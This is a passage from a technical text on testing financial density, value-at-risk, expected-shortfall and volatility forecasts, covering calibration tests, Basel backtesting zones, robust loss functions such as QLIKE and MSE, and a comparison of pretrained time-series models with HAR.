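Another check compares a forecaster's average score with the average expected if the forecasts were right. For a normal forecast with volatility σ, the expected CRPS is 0.564σ. The 0.5% forecaster above should expect 0.28 but gets 0.61, a sign of overconfidence. The 2% forecaster should expect 1.13 but gets 0.66, a sign of underconfidence. *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle, 2022) develops this comparison into a test for forecasts of several variables at once, where the usual PIT method can give different answers depending on the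 order of the variables.

### How bad forecasts produce a flat histogram

Suppose a share's daily volatility is 0.8% in calm periods, which make up three quarters of all days, and 2% in turbulent ones. Both kinds of period last for months. A forecaster states the same long-run distribution every day, a mixture of the normal curves for the two kinds of period. It has an 80% interval of ±1.33% and a 1% value-at-risk (VaR) of 3.5%.

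| | Calm days | Turbulent days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns inside the 80% interval | 90% | 49% | 80% |
| Losses beyond the 1% VaR | Practically none | 4% | 1% |

Across all days taken together, outcomes occur as often as forecast at every stated probability, and the histogram is flat. But the forecasts are too wide in calm periods and far too narrow in turbulent ones, when an investor most needs them.

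A check for independence can reveal the fault. In turbulent periods, many PIT values are close to 0 or 1, while in calm periods they cluster around 0.5. The values show almost no correlation from day to day, because the direction of each move is random, but their squared distances from 0.5 are correlated, because large distances tend to follow large ones.

Diebold and colleagues showed this with 8,000 daily returns simulated from a GARCH model, in which tomorrow's variance is a constant plus fractions of today's squared return and today's variance, so volatility clusters. They fitted forecasts to the first 4,000 days and tested them on the rest. The long-run distribution produced an almost perfect histogram, but the squared distances were strongly correlated. A GARCH model with normal shocks removed the correlation but left a slight butterfly shape in the histogram. Only a GARCH model with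 the correct fat-tailed shocks passed both checks.

They then tested forecasts of daily S&P 500 returns from 1979 to 1995. A fixed normal distribution failed both checks. A GARCH model removed the signs of missed volatility, and giving it fat tails improved the histogram slightly.

The tester can also draw separate histograms for calm and turbulent periods. As when scoring crashes, the tester must not select days by their outcome, so he or she has to sort each day using information available beforehand, such as the previous month's volatility.

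### Calibration and sharpness

Some poor forecasts pass the independence check as well. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 outcomes, each from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean drawn independently each time. The ideal forecaster knew the mean, unlike the long-run forecaster. The "unfocused" forecaster also knew the mean but blended the true distribution with a copy shifted up or down at random.

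| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of that interval | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Long-run | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |

All three histograms were essentially flat. Every unfocused forecast was biased, but the upward and downward biases cancelled out. The PIT values were independent because the means were, so testing the PIT values for correlation would not have distinguished the forecasters.

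Gneiting and colleagues recommend choosing the sharpest of the calibrated forecasts. A forecast is sharper when its distribution is more concentrated, whatever the outcome. In their simulation, the ideal forecaster had the narrowest intervals.

When volatility changes, however, average width can be a misleading way to compare forecasts. In the example of calm and turbulent periods, the long-run forecaster's 80% intervals are always 2.65 percentage points wide. A forecaster who knows the current volatility has intervals that average 2.82 points, because they widen so much in turbulent periods. The informed forecaster still has the better interval score, with an expected penalty of 3.86 against 4.42. A proper score is therefore a safer way to compare calibrated forecasts than width alone.

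### The Berkowitz test

Reading a histogram takes judgement, so many testers add a formal test. Berkowitz's test converts each PIT value into the standard normal value with the same cumulative probability. For a normal forecast, this is the return minus the forecast mean, divided by the forecast volatility, as in the fourth column of the first table. If the forecasts are correct, the converted values are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

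The test fits the equation

n(t) − μ = ρ(n(t−1) − μ) + ε(t)

where n(t) is the converted value on day t, μ is the mean, ρ measures the dependence on the previous day, and ε(t) is a normal error with variance σ². If L is the log-likelihood, the log of the probability density that the equation gives to the data, the test statistic is

2[L(μ̂, σ̂², ρ̂) − L(0, 1, 0)]

The hats mark the values that fit the data best. The statistic measures how much better they fit than the values implied by correct forecasts. The tester rejects the forecasts at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 7.81, the cut-off for a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

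De Raaij and Raunig (2002), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with an Application to Stock Market Returns*, showed that the test misses two common faults. They simulated GARCH returns with fat-tailed shocks 10,000 times for each setting and applied three tests to the converted values. The Berkowitz test was one. Another was their own regression test, which also checks whether past squared values predict the current one. The third, the Jarque–Bera test, checks whether the values are too lopsided or too fat-tailed to be normal. These are the shares of forecasts rejected at the 5% level after 1,000 days, for a typical amount of clustering:

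| Forecast | Berkowitz | Regression | Jarque–Bera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Correct volatility, normal shape | 2% | 4% | 100% |
| Constant volatility, normal shape | 5% | 75% | 100% |

The Berkowitz test rejected the wrong forecasts no more often than the correct ones. If a normal forecast has the right mean and volatility, the converted values have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlation, whatever the true shape of the return distribution. A constant forecast equal to the long-run volatility also gives converted values with an average variance of 1.

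The regression test needs a lot of data. After 200 days, it detected the constant volatility in only 22% of simulations. When volatility reacted weakly to each day's return and faded slowly, it did so in 11% even after 1,000 days. The Jarque–Bera test did well because both wrong forecasts had a normal shape, but it has little power against a forecaster who states the correct long-run distribution.

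Ghalanos's *BerkowitzTest* documents software that reports the Jarque–Bera statistic alongside the Berkowitz test. *Evaluating Risk Models with Likelihood Ratio Tests* recommends keeping the Berkowitz approach and adding other diagnostic tests.

### Seven models on three stock indices

De Raaij and Raunig also tested seven models on the daily returns of the S&P 500, the German DAX and the Austrian ATX. They fitted the models to data up to January 1996 and tested them on the next four years (1,044 days). The table shows three of the models. The last column gives the p-value of a test for leftover volatility clustering, where a value below 0.05 indicates that the model missed some of the clustering.

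| Index | Model | Berkowitz (cut-off 7.81) | Jarque–Bera (cut-off 5.99) | Leftover clustering, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | GARCH, normal | 21.9 | 699.4 | 0.30 |
| S&P 500 | GARCH, fat tails | 21.5 | 10.5 | 0.42 |
| S&P 500 | Constant volatility, fat tails | 213.9 | 20.3 | 0.00 |
| DAX | GARCH, normal | 19.9 | 140.2 | 0.08 |
| DAX | GARCH, fat tails | 14.2 | 19.1 | 0.69 |
| DAX | Constant volatility, fat tails | 118.6 | 19.8 | 0.00 |
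| ATX | GARCH, normal | 4.3 | 161.4 | 0.48 |
| ATX | GARCH, fat tails | 2.0 | 9.2 | 0.66 |
| ATX | Constant volatility, fat tails | 34.6 | 6.9 | 0.00 |

One test is not enough to check a forecast. The normal GARCH forecasts for the ATX easily passed the Berkowitz test, but their tails were much too thin. J.P. Morgan's RiskMetrics method captured the clustering in all three indices but failed the other two tests each time.

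The constant-volatility model is a real example of the long-run forecaster. It passed the Jarque–Bera test for every index on the data used to fit it, but did not capture volatility clustering. Its long-run distribution then went out of date, as the S&P 500's daily volatility rose from 0.64% in the fitting period to 1.09% in the test period.

GARCH with fat tails came closest to passing, with only one failure on the ATX. It had passed every test on the earlier data. Its forecasts were symmetric, but the converted values were still skewed towards large losses. For the S&P 500, the converted values also had a variance of 1.20 instead of 1, so the forecast volatility was about a tenth too low.

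The published version of *Evaluating density forecasts from models of stock market returns* (De Raaij and Raunig, 2005) concludes that no model gave fully acceptable forecasts out of sample. The models can still be useful, because a thousand days of data are enough to reject a model for fairly small errors, and allowing for fat tails clearly improved the forecasts.

### Estimated parameters

A model can have the correct form and still give wrong probabilities because its parameters are estimates. Suppose returns are normal with constant volatility, and a modeller estimates that volatility from the last 20 returns. Losses exceed the resulting 1% VaR on about 1.5% of days, because underestimates of volatility add more of these days than overestimates remove. With 250 returns, the figure is 1.04%.

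The modeller can widen the distribution to allow for estimation error. Diebold and colleagues deliberately left this error out of their tests, partly because it is small with thousands of days of data. To the user, forecasts that are too narrow are faulty whether the cause is the model or its estimates.

Testing on in-sample data creates the opposite problem: the PIT values look too uniform, and the standard cut-offs reject too few bad models.

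### Calibration in the tails

A forecast can pass an ordinary calibration check and still be wrong about extreme losses, because they affect only a small part of the histogram. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proposes two checks for outcomes beyond a high threshold.

One check compares how often large losses occur with how often the model predicts them. If the model forecasts normally distributed daily returns with a mean of zero and a volatility of 1%, the predicted probability of a loss of more than 2% is 2.3%, or about 23 such losses in 1,000 days. If 35 occur, the ratio of actual to expected losses is about 1.5, and the model understates the risk.

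The other concerns how severe they are. For each loss l beyond the threshold t, the tester calculates

(F(l) − F(t)) ÷ (1 − F(t))

where F gives the forecast probability of a loss no larger than the stated one. In the same example, a loss of 3% gives 0.94, which means that the model expected 94% of losses beyond 2% to be smaller than this. These values should again be uniform.

A forecast needs to pass both checks. If a model assigns every large loss half its correct probability, the severity values will still be uniform, because the relative probabilities of those losses are unchanged.

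Training a model to do better in the tails can make it worse elsewhere. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, found this in forecasts of British wind speeds. Even their more flexible models were not calibrated for extreme winds. Penalising errors in the tail during training improved calibration there but worsened it overall. A bank faces the same trade-off whenever its model has the wrong form, though the size of the trade-off may differ in markets.

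### Counting losses beyond value-at-risk

Banks often check just one point of the distribution, the VaR. The course notes *Value-at-Risk, Expected Shortfall and Density Forecasting* give the example of a £10 million portfolio whose daily return is normal with a mean of 0.1% and a volatility of 1.5%. Its one-day 5% VaR is £236,728, so the portfolio should lose more than that on one day in twenty. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR is called an exceedance, or exception.

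Kupiec's test, from 1995, checks whether exceedances occur at the stated rate. With x exceedances in n days and a stated probability p, the statistic is

2[x ln((x/n)/p) + (n − x) ln((1 − x/n)/(1 − p))]

and the cut-off at the 5% level is 3.84. A 1% VaR should produce 2.5 exceedances in 250 days on average. Six give 2[6 ln(2.4) + 244 ln(0.976/0.99)] = 3.56, so the model passes. Seven give 5.50, and it fails.

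The test also rejects the model if there are no exceedances, because the statistic is then 5.03. A correct model has an 8% chance of this, so the test rejects about 9.5% of correct models rather than the intended 5%. The test also has little power with only 250 days of data. If losses exceed the VaR on 2% of days, twice the stated rate, it rejects the model only 24% of the time, compared with about 78% after 1,000 days.

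Kupiec's test ignores when the exceedances happen. Christoffersen's test, published in 1998, checks whether an exceedance is more likely on the day after another one. The tester counts four kinds of consecutive days. For example, n(01) is the number of times an exceedance followed a day without one, and n(11) the number of times an exceedance followed another. If a is the chance of an exceedance after a normal day and b the chance after an exceedance, the likelihood of the sequence is

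L(a, b) = (1 − a)^n(00) × a^n(01) × (1 − b)^n(10) × b^n(11)

The test statistic is twice the increase in ln L from fitting a and b separately instead of fitting one value for both. The cut-off is again 3.84.

If no two of the six exceedances that passed Kupiec's test are on consecutive days, Christoffersen's statistic is about 0.3. With one consecutive pair it is 2.4, and with two separate pairs it is 8.1, so the model fails. The tester can also add the two tests' statistics and compare the sum, which is 11.7 with two pairs, with a cut-off of 5.99.

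Christoffersen's test compares each day only with the day before, so it can miss clusters in which exceedances are separated by a few days. In the earlier example, losses exceeded the long-run forecaster's VaR on 4% of turbulent days and almost never on calm ones. These exceedances are severely clustered, but two would fall on consecutive days only about once in ten years. Comparing exceedance rates in calm and turbulent periods would reveal the clustering much sooner.

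### The Basel zones

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, sorts risk models into three zones by their number of exceedances of the 1% VaR over about 250 trading days. More exceedances mean a higher multiplier on the bank's capital requirement, the amount of its own money it must have to absorb losses. The last two columns give the probability of each zone if exceedances are independent.

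| Zone | Exceedances | Multiplier | True rate 1% (correct model) | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89% | 44% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | Below 0.1% | 3% |

About 11% of correct models fall outside the green zone, while 44% of models with twice the stated exceedance rate stay in it. The Basel Committee acknowledges that accurate models can land in the amber zone but considers inaccurate ones more likely to. A red-zone result is much stronger evidence that a model is inaccurate, but few models whose exceedance rate is only double the stated one land there.

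The zones apply to banks that use their own models to calculate capital for market risk. Under the current Basel text, each trading desk must also pass backtests and a "profit and loss attribution" test, which the bank repeats every quarter. The attribution test checks how well the risk model explains the desk's profits and losses.

These rules bind banks only once national authorities adopt them. The Basel Committee's *MAR32 Internal models approach* (2020) gives 1 January 2023 as the effective date, but in late 2026 several large jurisdictions were still revising their versions:

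- In the United States, the proposal had no deadline in May, as Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, reported.
- The United Kingdom was reviewing the American and European proposals before finalising its rules for banks' own models, according to Devasabai (2026), in *BoE’s Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models*.
- The European Union granted temporary relief in June, but Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, reported that this had done little to encourage the use of such models. The final reforms were still unsettled on 3 December, according to Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*.

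Some banks avoid the issue by using the regulator's standard formulas. BMO and UBS, which already operate under the new rules, chose that option (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). Risk managers expect the reforms to increase banks' use of their own models only slightly (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

### Expected shortfall

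Expected shortfall is the average loss on days when the loss exceeds the VaR, so unlike VaR, it depends on how large those losses are. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* bases capital on expected shortfall, although the zones are still based on the number of VaR exceedances. For normal returns with a mean of zero and a volatility of 1%, the 2.5% VaR is 1.96% and the expected shortfall is 2.34%.

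No loss function can reliably score expected shortfall on its own. Expected shortfall here is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. If one investment always loses 2%, and another loses 4% with a probability of 2.5% and otherwise nothing, both have an expected shortfall of 2%. If a suitable loss function existed, 2% would be the best forecast for each, and therefore also for an investment that a coin toss selects from the two. But the worst 5% of outcomes for that investment consist of a 1.25% chance of losing 4% and a 3.75% chance of losing 2%, so its expected shortfall is 2.5%.

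The solution is to score VaR and expected shortfall together. Taylor and Wang (2025), in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, use such a score to combine forecasts from up to 90 methods. With losses as positive numbers and constants left out, it is

ln e + (1/e) × [v + max(l − v, 0)/α]

where v is the forecast VaR, e the forecast expected shortfall, l the actual loss and α the tail probability, such as 2.5%. The expected value of the square bracket is lowest when v is the true VaR, and it then equals the true expected shortfall. The score becomes ln e + (true expected shortfall)/e, which is lowest when e is also correct.

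### Backtests that can stop at any time

Kupiec's cut-off is valid only if the tester fixes the number of days in advance. A supervisor who runs the test every evening and acts on the first failure will reject many correct models, because each extra test is another chance of a false alarm.

E-value backtests avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecast is correct. The tester starts with 1 and multiplies by a new e-value each day, like a gambler who reinvests all winnings in fair bets against the forecasts. If the forecasts are correct, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the tester checks it.

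For a 1% VaR, one possible e-value is 2 on a day with an exceedance and 98/99 on any other day. Its expected value is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 98/99 = 1. Five exceedances in the first 50 days bring the product of the daily e-values to 20.3, above the rejection threshold of 20, so the tester can reject the model without waiting for the full year. The test has less power at a fixed date than Kupiec's test, because it needs eight exceedances in 250 days to reject the model and Kupiec's needs seven. If the true exceedance rate is 2%, the test typically takes about three years to detect the problem.

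The same method works for expected shortfall. The tester divides the part of the loss beyond the VaR by α(e − v). If the VaR is correct and the expected shortfall is not too low, this ratio has an expected value of at most 1. Staking 1% on it each day gives a multiplier of 0.99 plus 1% of the ratio. With the normal forecast above, a loss of 2.5% multiplies the product by about 1.6 and a loss of 4% by about 3.2, whereas a VaR backtest counts each loss as one exceedance.

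## Scoring volatility forecasts when true volatility is never seen

A VaR backtest records only whether each day's loss exceeded a limit, so it ignores most of the information about volatility in the returns. A tester can learn more by scoring the volatility forecast itself every day. True volatility can't be observed, so testers score the forecast against a volatility proxy, an observable number that is noisy but right on average. They normally compare variances instead of volatilities because an unbiased proxy is much easier to find for variance.

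### Squared returns

If a day's return r has mean zero and variance σ², then r² has expected value σ², whatever the shape of the distribution. The squared return is therefore an unbiased proxy for the variance, and it requires only closing prices. But it is very noisy. If returns are normally distributed, r² is less than a tenth of the true variance on a quarter of days and more than 3.8 times it on one day in twenty.

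This noise makes good forecasts look bad. Suppose a forecaster knows the true variance every day, and a tester calculates R², the share of the variation in squared returns that the forecasts explain. Let c be the variance of σ² over time divided by the square of its average, and let k be the kurtosis of each day's return, which is its expected fourth power divided by σ⁴. Then

R² = c ÷ (k(1 + c) − 1)

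For normal returns k is 3, so R² is c/(2 + 3c), which stays below one third however much volatility varies. In the earlier example, with volatility of 0.8% on three quarters of days and 2% on the rest, c is 0.97 and the perfect forecast has an R² of only 20%. Fat tails lower the upper limit on R², which is one sixth when the kurtosis is 6.

Patton (2007), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, credits Andersen and Bollerslev (1998) with a compelling account of how a noisy proxy inflates a forecast's measured errors. Even a perfect volatility model might have an R² of no more than 10% or 20% against squared returns, so an R² that low is not evidence that a model forecasts badly. Andersen and Bollerslev's title, *Answering the Skeptics*, refers to critics who had taken low R² values as evidence against standard volatility models.

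### Realised variance

Prices within the day give a better proxy. Realised variance is the sum of the squared returns over m short intervals:

RV = r(1)² + r(2)² + … + r(m)²

If volatility is constant within the day and returns are normal, the squared error of this proxy averages 2σ⁴/m, compared with 2σ⁴ for the squared daily return. The New York Stock Exchange is open for six and a half hours a day, or 13 half-hour returns or 78 five-minute returns. The last column of the table reuses the example of calm and turbulent days.

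| Proxy | Typical error, as a share of the true variance | R² of a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Squared daily return | 141% | 20% |
| Daily high-low range | 64% | 55% |
| Half-hour returns | 39% | 76% |
| Five-minute returns | 16% | 95% |

A tester without intraday prices can use the daily range, since many data sources list each day's high and low. To estimate the day's variance, the tester squares the log of the high-to-low ratio and divides by 4 ln 2, or about 2.77. This estimate is about as accurate as realised variance from five intraday returns, but the divisor is right only if the log price follows Brownian motion without drift.

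Recorded prices bounce between the prices at which dealers buy and sell, and they move in whole ticks. These errors prevent ever shorter intervals from revealing the variance exactly, which they would do in theory. If each recorded log price contains an independent error with variance ω², every return contains two of these errors, and the expected realised variance from m returns becomes σ² + 2mω².

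Suppose a share has a daily volatility of 1% and a gap of 0.04% between the buying and selling prices, so that each recorded price is 0.02% above or below the midpoint. The bounce between these two prices inflates realised variance by 1% with half-hour returns, 6% with five-minute returns and 31% with one-minute returns. With one-second returns, realised variance is nearly 20 times the true variance.

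The usual compromise is to sample prices every five minutes. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, cites a 2015 comparison by Liu, Patton and Sheppard that found this interval hard to beat across several kinds of asset. For shares, realised variance leaves out the move between one day's close and the next day's open. Unless the tester adds the squared overnight return, good forecasts of close-to-close variance will look too high.

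### Loss functions that reward the wrong forecast

A few turbulent days can dominate an average of squared errors, so many researchers have used losses less sensitive to extremes, such as the absolute error. Patton shows that this can lead them to pick a worse forecast over a better one.

Suppose returns are normal with a true variance of 1, and the proxy is the squared return. The median again minimizes expected absolute error, and the median of r² is 0.45. A forecaster who states 0.45 every day has an average absolute error of 0.86, compared with 0.97 for one who states the true variance. With more data, the tester would become more confident in the wrong forecast. If a bank then based its 1% VaR on that forecast, losses would exceed the VaR on about 6% of days.

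Squared error on volatility has a similar fault. It compares the size of the return with the square root of the variance forecast h, and is lowest when √h equals the average size of a return. For normal returns that average is 0.80σ, so the best-scoring variance forecast is 0.64σ² rather than the true variance, σ².

The table gives the forecast that scores best under each loss, as a multiple of the true variance. The fat-tailed returns have a kurtosis of 6, and the percentage errors are percentages of the forecast.

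| Loss | Squared return, normal | Squared return, fat tails | Five-minute returns, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on variance (MSE) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QLIKE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Absolute error on variance | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Squared error on volatility | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Squared error on log variance | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Squared percentage error | 3.00 | 6.00 | 1.03 |
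| Absolute percentage error | 2.36 | 2.73 | 1.02 |

Some of these losses favor higher forecasts and others favor lower ones, which helps explain why studies that use many of them often find a different best forecast for each.

Five-minute data nearly remove the problem in the last column, but that column is based on constant volatility within the day. Patton and Sheppard (2007), in *Evaluating Volatility and Correlation Forecasts*, simulated a market whose volatility can change abruptly enough to mimic price jumps. Even with five-minute returns, a forecast of 0.35 times the true variance scored best on absolute error, and one of 6.7 times the true variance scored best on squared percentage error.

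### Why MSE and QLIKE work

Patton calls a loss function robust if it ranks any two forecasts the same way, in expectation, with every unbiased proxy as with the true variance. This differs from the usual statistical meaning of "robust", which is resistance to extreme observations. With p for the proxy and h for the variance forecast, the two best-known robust losses are

MSE: (p − h)²

QLIKE: p/h − ln(p/h) − 1

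The expected MSE is (σ² − h)² plus the variance of the proxy. That variance is the same for every forecast, so it cancels when the tester compares two of them. In QLIKE, the only term that involves both the proxy and the forecast is p/h, and its expected value is σ²/h, so the noise averages out.

Patton proves that, under mild conditions, a loss is robust if and only if it has the form

D(h) + B(p) + C(h)(p − h)

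where C is a decreasing function, D is its integral and B can be any smooth function of the proxy. C(h) = 1/h gives QLIKE and C(h) = −2h gives MSE. Infinitely many losses fit this form, but MSE is the only one that depends solely on the difference between proxy and forecast, and QLIKE is the only one that depends solely on their ratio.

With some of the other loss functions, changing the units of the data can change which forecast scores better. Patton gives an example in which a forecast of one third of the true variance beats a forecast of one and a half times that variance, but the ranking reverses when the units change. Rankings by MSE and QLIKE do not depend on the units.

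If the price does not change, the squared return is zero and the QLIKE formula above is undefined. The tester can instead use ln h + p/h, which differs only by an amount that is the same for every forecast. With squared returns as the proxy, this is twice the log score of a normal forecast with mean zero, apart from a constant.

A good proxy still helps when the loss function is robust. Holzmann and Klar, in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, prove that a less noisy unbiased proxy keeps the expected ranking and makes the difference between two forecasts' losses less variable. In their example, they simulate returns from a GARCH model and compare 1,000 daily forecasts from a GARCH model with 1,000 from an ARCH(1) model, which bases tomorrow's variance on today's squared return alone. The test statistic is the average difference in loss divided by its standard error, and a value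 above 1.64 favours GARCH at the 5% level.

| Proxy and loss | Test statistic |
|---|---|
| Squared returns, MSE | 0.79 |
| Five-minute returns, MSE | 3.98 |
| Five-minute returns, QLIKE | 5.59 |

The forecasts are the same in all three rows. A tester with only squared returns and MSE would have found no significant difference between a correct model and a clearly worse one. Holzmann and Klar found a weaker version of this pattern for Bitcoin from 2018 to 2021, where intraday data helped considerably with QLIKE but only slightly with MSE.

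### When two sound losses disagree

Suppose the true variance is always 1. One forecaster predicts 0.5 and another predicts 2. The table gives their expected losses, first against the true variance and then against the squares of normally distributed returns.

| Forecast | QLIKE, truth | QLIKE, squared return | MSE, truth | MSE, squared return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.307 | 1.577 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
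| 1 (true) | 0 | 1.270 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 1.463 | 1 | 3 |

The true variance scores best under both losses, and the noisy proxy raises every score in a column by the same amount. But QLIKE ranks the forecast of twice the true variance above the forecast of half the true variance, while MSE reverses that order.

Reschenhofer, Stark and Mangat (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, object to the common practice of using only losses that are robust in Patton's sense, because two such losses can produce completely contradictory rankings. They are right that the rankings can conflict. Patton himself had found a mild case in forecasts of the volatility of IBM shares over 2,500 days to the end of 2003. With realised variance as the proxy, RiskMetrics scored significantly better than a plain average of the last 60 squared returns under QLIKE, but worse under MSE, though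 not significantly.

However, the contradiction in the table is just as large when the tester knows the true variance, so neither better data nor a different proxy would remove it. Patton's result guarantees only that each robust loss ranks forecasts as it would if the true variance were known, and that no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true variance. Two robust losses can still disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better, just as the log score and the CRPS can.

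Reschenhofer and colleagues instead propose losses based on fat-tailed distributions, one for daily data and one for intraday data. MSE gives extreme days too much influence, which these losses limit. According to Patton and Sheppard, a test that uses MSE with squared returns is reliable only if returns raised to slightly more than the eighth power have a finite average, and market returns may well fail that condition. But the proposed losses are not exactly robust to proxy noise, so they can favour a wrong forecast over the true variance if their assumed distribution is wrong. They also don't remove disagreement between losses, since each weights errors in its own way.

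The tester still has to choose between QLIKE and MSE. QLIKE penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount, which suits risk management. It also gives a percentage error the same weight on every day. Under MSE, a 20% error on a day with 2% volatility adds 39 times as much to the loss as one on a day with 0.8% volatility, so a few turbulent weeks can determine the result. If the two losses rank the forecasts differently, the tester should look for an error in the level of the forecasts, as in the table, where rescaling would make both forecasts perfect.

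### The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression

Mincer and Zarnowitz proposed a simple check on the level and scale of a forecast in 1969. For variance forecasts, the tester fits

p = α + βh + error

and tests whether the intercept α is 0 and the slope β is 1. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts swing too widely. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, for example, the variance averages 2 when the forecast is 3, and 0.75 when the forecast is 0.5. A slope above 1 means that the forecasts move too little. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is positive, they are too low by a constant amount.

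If true volatility varies, a forecaster who always states half the true variance gets a slope of 2, and one who always states twice the true variance gets 0.5. Both have the same R² as a perfect forecast. Ranking models by R² alone therefore misses errors that the slope and intercept would reveal.

Some researchers run the regression on square roots or logarithms to reduce the influence of extreme days. When squared returns are the proxy, this leads them to reject perfect forecasts. Patton and Sheppard show that, under normal returns, a perfect forecast gets a slope of 0.80 instead of 1 in the square-root version and an intercept of −1.27 instead of 0 in the logarithmic version.

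A better remedy is to divide the whole equation by the forecast:

p/h = α(1/h) + β + error

The weighted version gives less weight to days with high volatility, because the proxy is noisiest then. Patton and Sheppard compared the two versions on simulated GARCH returns, with 10,000 repetitions for each setting. With 100 days of squared returns, the ordinary version rejected a correct forecast 23% of the time and the weighted version 11%, compared with the intended 5%. With half-hour returns, the rates were 9% and 7%.

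They also measured how often the tests caught forecasts that had the right average variance but let shocks fade too quickly or too slowly. With squared returns, the weighted version did about as well as the ordinary one did with twice as many days. The choice of proxy mattered more, since 100 days of realised variance from half-hour returns gave about as much power as 1,000 days of squared returns. In direct comparisons between two forecasts, QLIKE generally had the most power of the robust losses they tried. Because the simulated returns were well behaved, QLIKE's advantage over MSE may be larger in real markets.

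### Pretrained models against a simple regression

Brini's study shows how much these choices matter when the models are close in accuracy. It tests nine pretrained time-series models, which are neural networks trained on large collections of series on subjects such as weather, energy and retail sales. They can forecast a new series without further training.

The main benchmark is a version of HAR (short for heterogeneous autoregressive), the volatility model from the earlier contest between share price forecasts. Corsi published it in 2009, with the formula

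tomorrow's volatility = β₀ + β₁ × (today's) + β₂ × (5-day average) + β₃ × (22-day average)

Log-HAR uses the logarithms of these quantities. Brini compared the pretrained models with Log-HAR and seven other statistical models on 40 American shares, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. The models forecast realised volatility, calculated from five-minute returns, 1, 5 and 22 trading days ahead. The share data run from 2015 to January 2026. Brini refitted the statistical models every day on the latest 1,000 days.

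The table gives each model's QLIKE divided by Log-HAR's, averaged over the 50 assets, so a figure below 1 means the model did better than Log-HAR. For the last three columns, Brini first multiplied each model's variance forecasts, including Log-HAR's, by the average ratio of realised to forecast variance over that model's latest 250 forecasts with known outcomes.

| Model | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days | 1 day, rescaled | 5 days, rescaled | 22 days, rescaled |
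|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Time Mixers (TTM) | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 | 1.016 | 1.016 | 0.982 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 | 0.980 | 1.001 | 1.037 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1.039 | 1.113 | 1.260 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 1.034 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base) | 1.065 | 1.088 | 1.180 | 0.991 | 0.985 | 1.031 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 | 1.582 | 1.626 | 1.096 |
| HAR | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 | 1.001 | 0.990 | 1.005 |

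Before rescaling, only TTM beat Log-HAR at every horizon, by 1.1% to 1.6%. TTM is the smallest of the nine models, with fewer than a million parameters. Rescaling removed its advantage at one and five days but left it ahead at 22 days. Rescaling also put TimesFM, Moirai and Chronos-Bolt slightly ahead of Log-HAR at one day, so it changed which pretrained models looked useful.

The reason is that every model's forecasts were too low on average. All the models in the table forecast volatility, which Brini squared to get a variance, and the square of an average is less than the average of the squares. If volatility is equally likely to be 1% or 2%, the average is 1.5%, which squares to 2.25, but the expected variance is 2.5.

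At the one-day horizon, the ratio of realised to forecast variance averaged 1.125 for Log-HAR and 1.052 for TTM. If that ratio averages a, multiplying every forecast by a lowers the average QLIKE by a − 1 − ln a. The reduction is about 3.7% of Log-HAR's loss and 0.7% of TTM's. The gap between these reductions is larger than TTM's lead of 1.6%.

Brini also corrected each forecast with a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression on the model's own past forecasts. At one day, this lowered TimesFM's QLIKE from 0.195 to 0.190 and raised TTM's from 0.192 to 0.198, while Log-HAR's barely changed, from 0.196 to 0.195. At 22 days, the correction made every model worse, and Log-HAR's QLIKE rose from 0.545 to 0.798. Forecasts for overlapping months provide few independent outcomes, so the estimated slopes and intercepts added more error than they removed.

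The choice of loss changed the ranking too. Chronos-Bolt had a lower average squared error than Log-HAR at all three horizons but a higher QLIKE, because its variance forecasts were lower. Squared error on volatility, which Brini used, is not a robust loss, but with five-minute returns the distortion from proxy noise should usually be small.

TTM's result does not seem to come from having memorized past data, a problem that can spoil backtests of language models. Its weights date from January 2025 at the latest. Its one-day ratio to Log-HAR rose from 0.980 before then to 1.005 over the next 250 trading days, but its performance relative to four statistical models did not change significantly.

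TTM and Log-HAR make somewhat different errors. A simple average of their forecasts had ratios of 0.978, 0.986 and 0.982, at least as good as either model alone. For an investor who adjusts a holding daily to keep its volatility constant, switching from Log-HAR to TTM would have been worth about 0.02% of wealth a year before trading costs. A perfect forecast of the next day's realised variance would have been worth 0.46%.

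## Testing whether one model forecasts better than another

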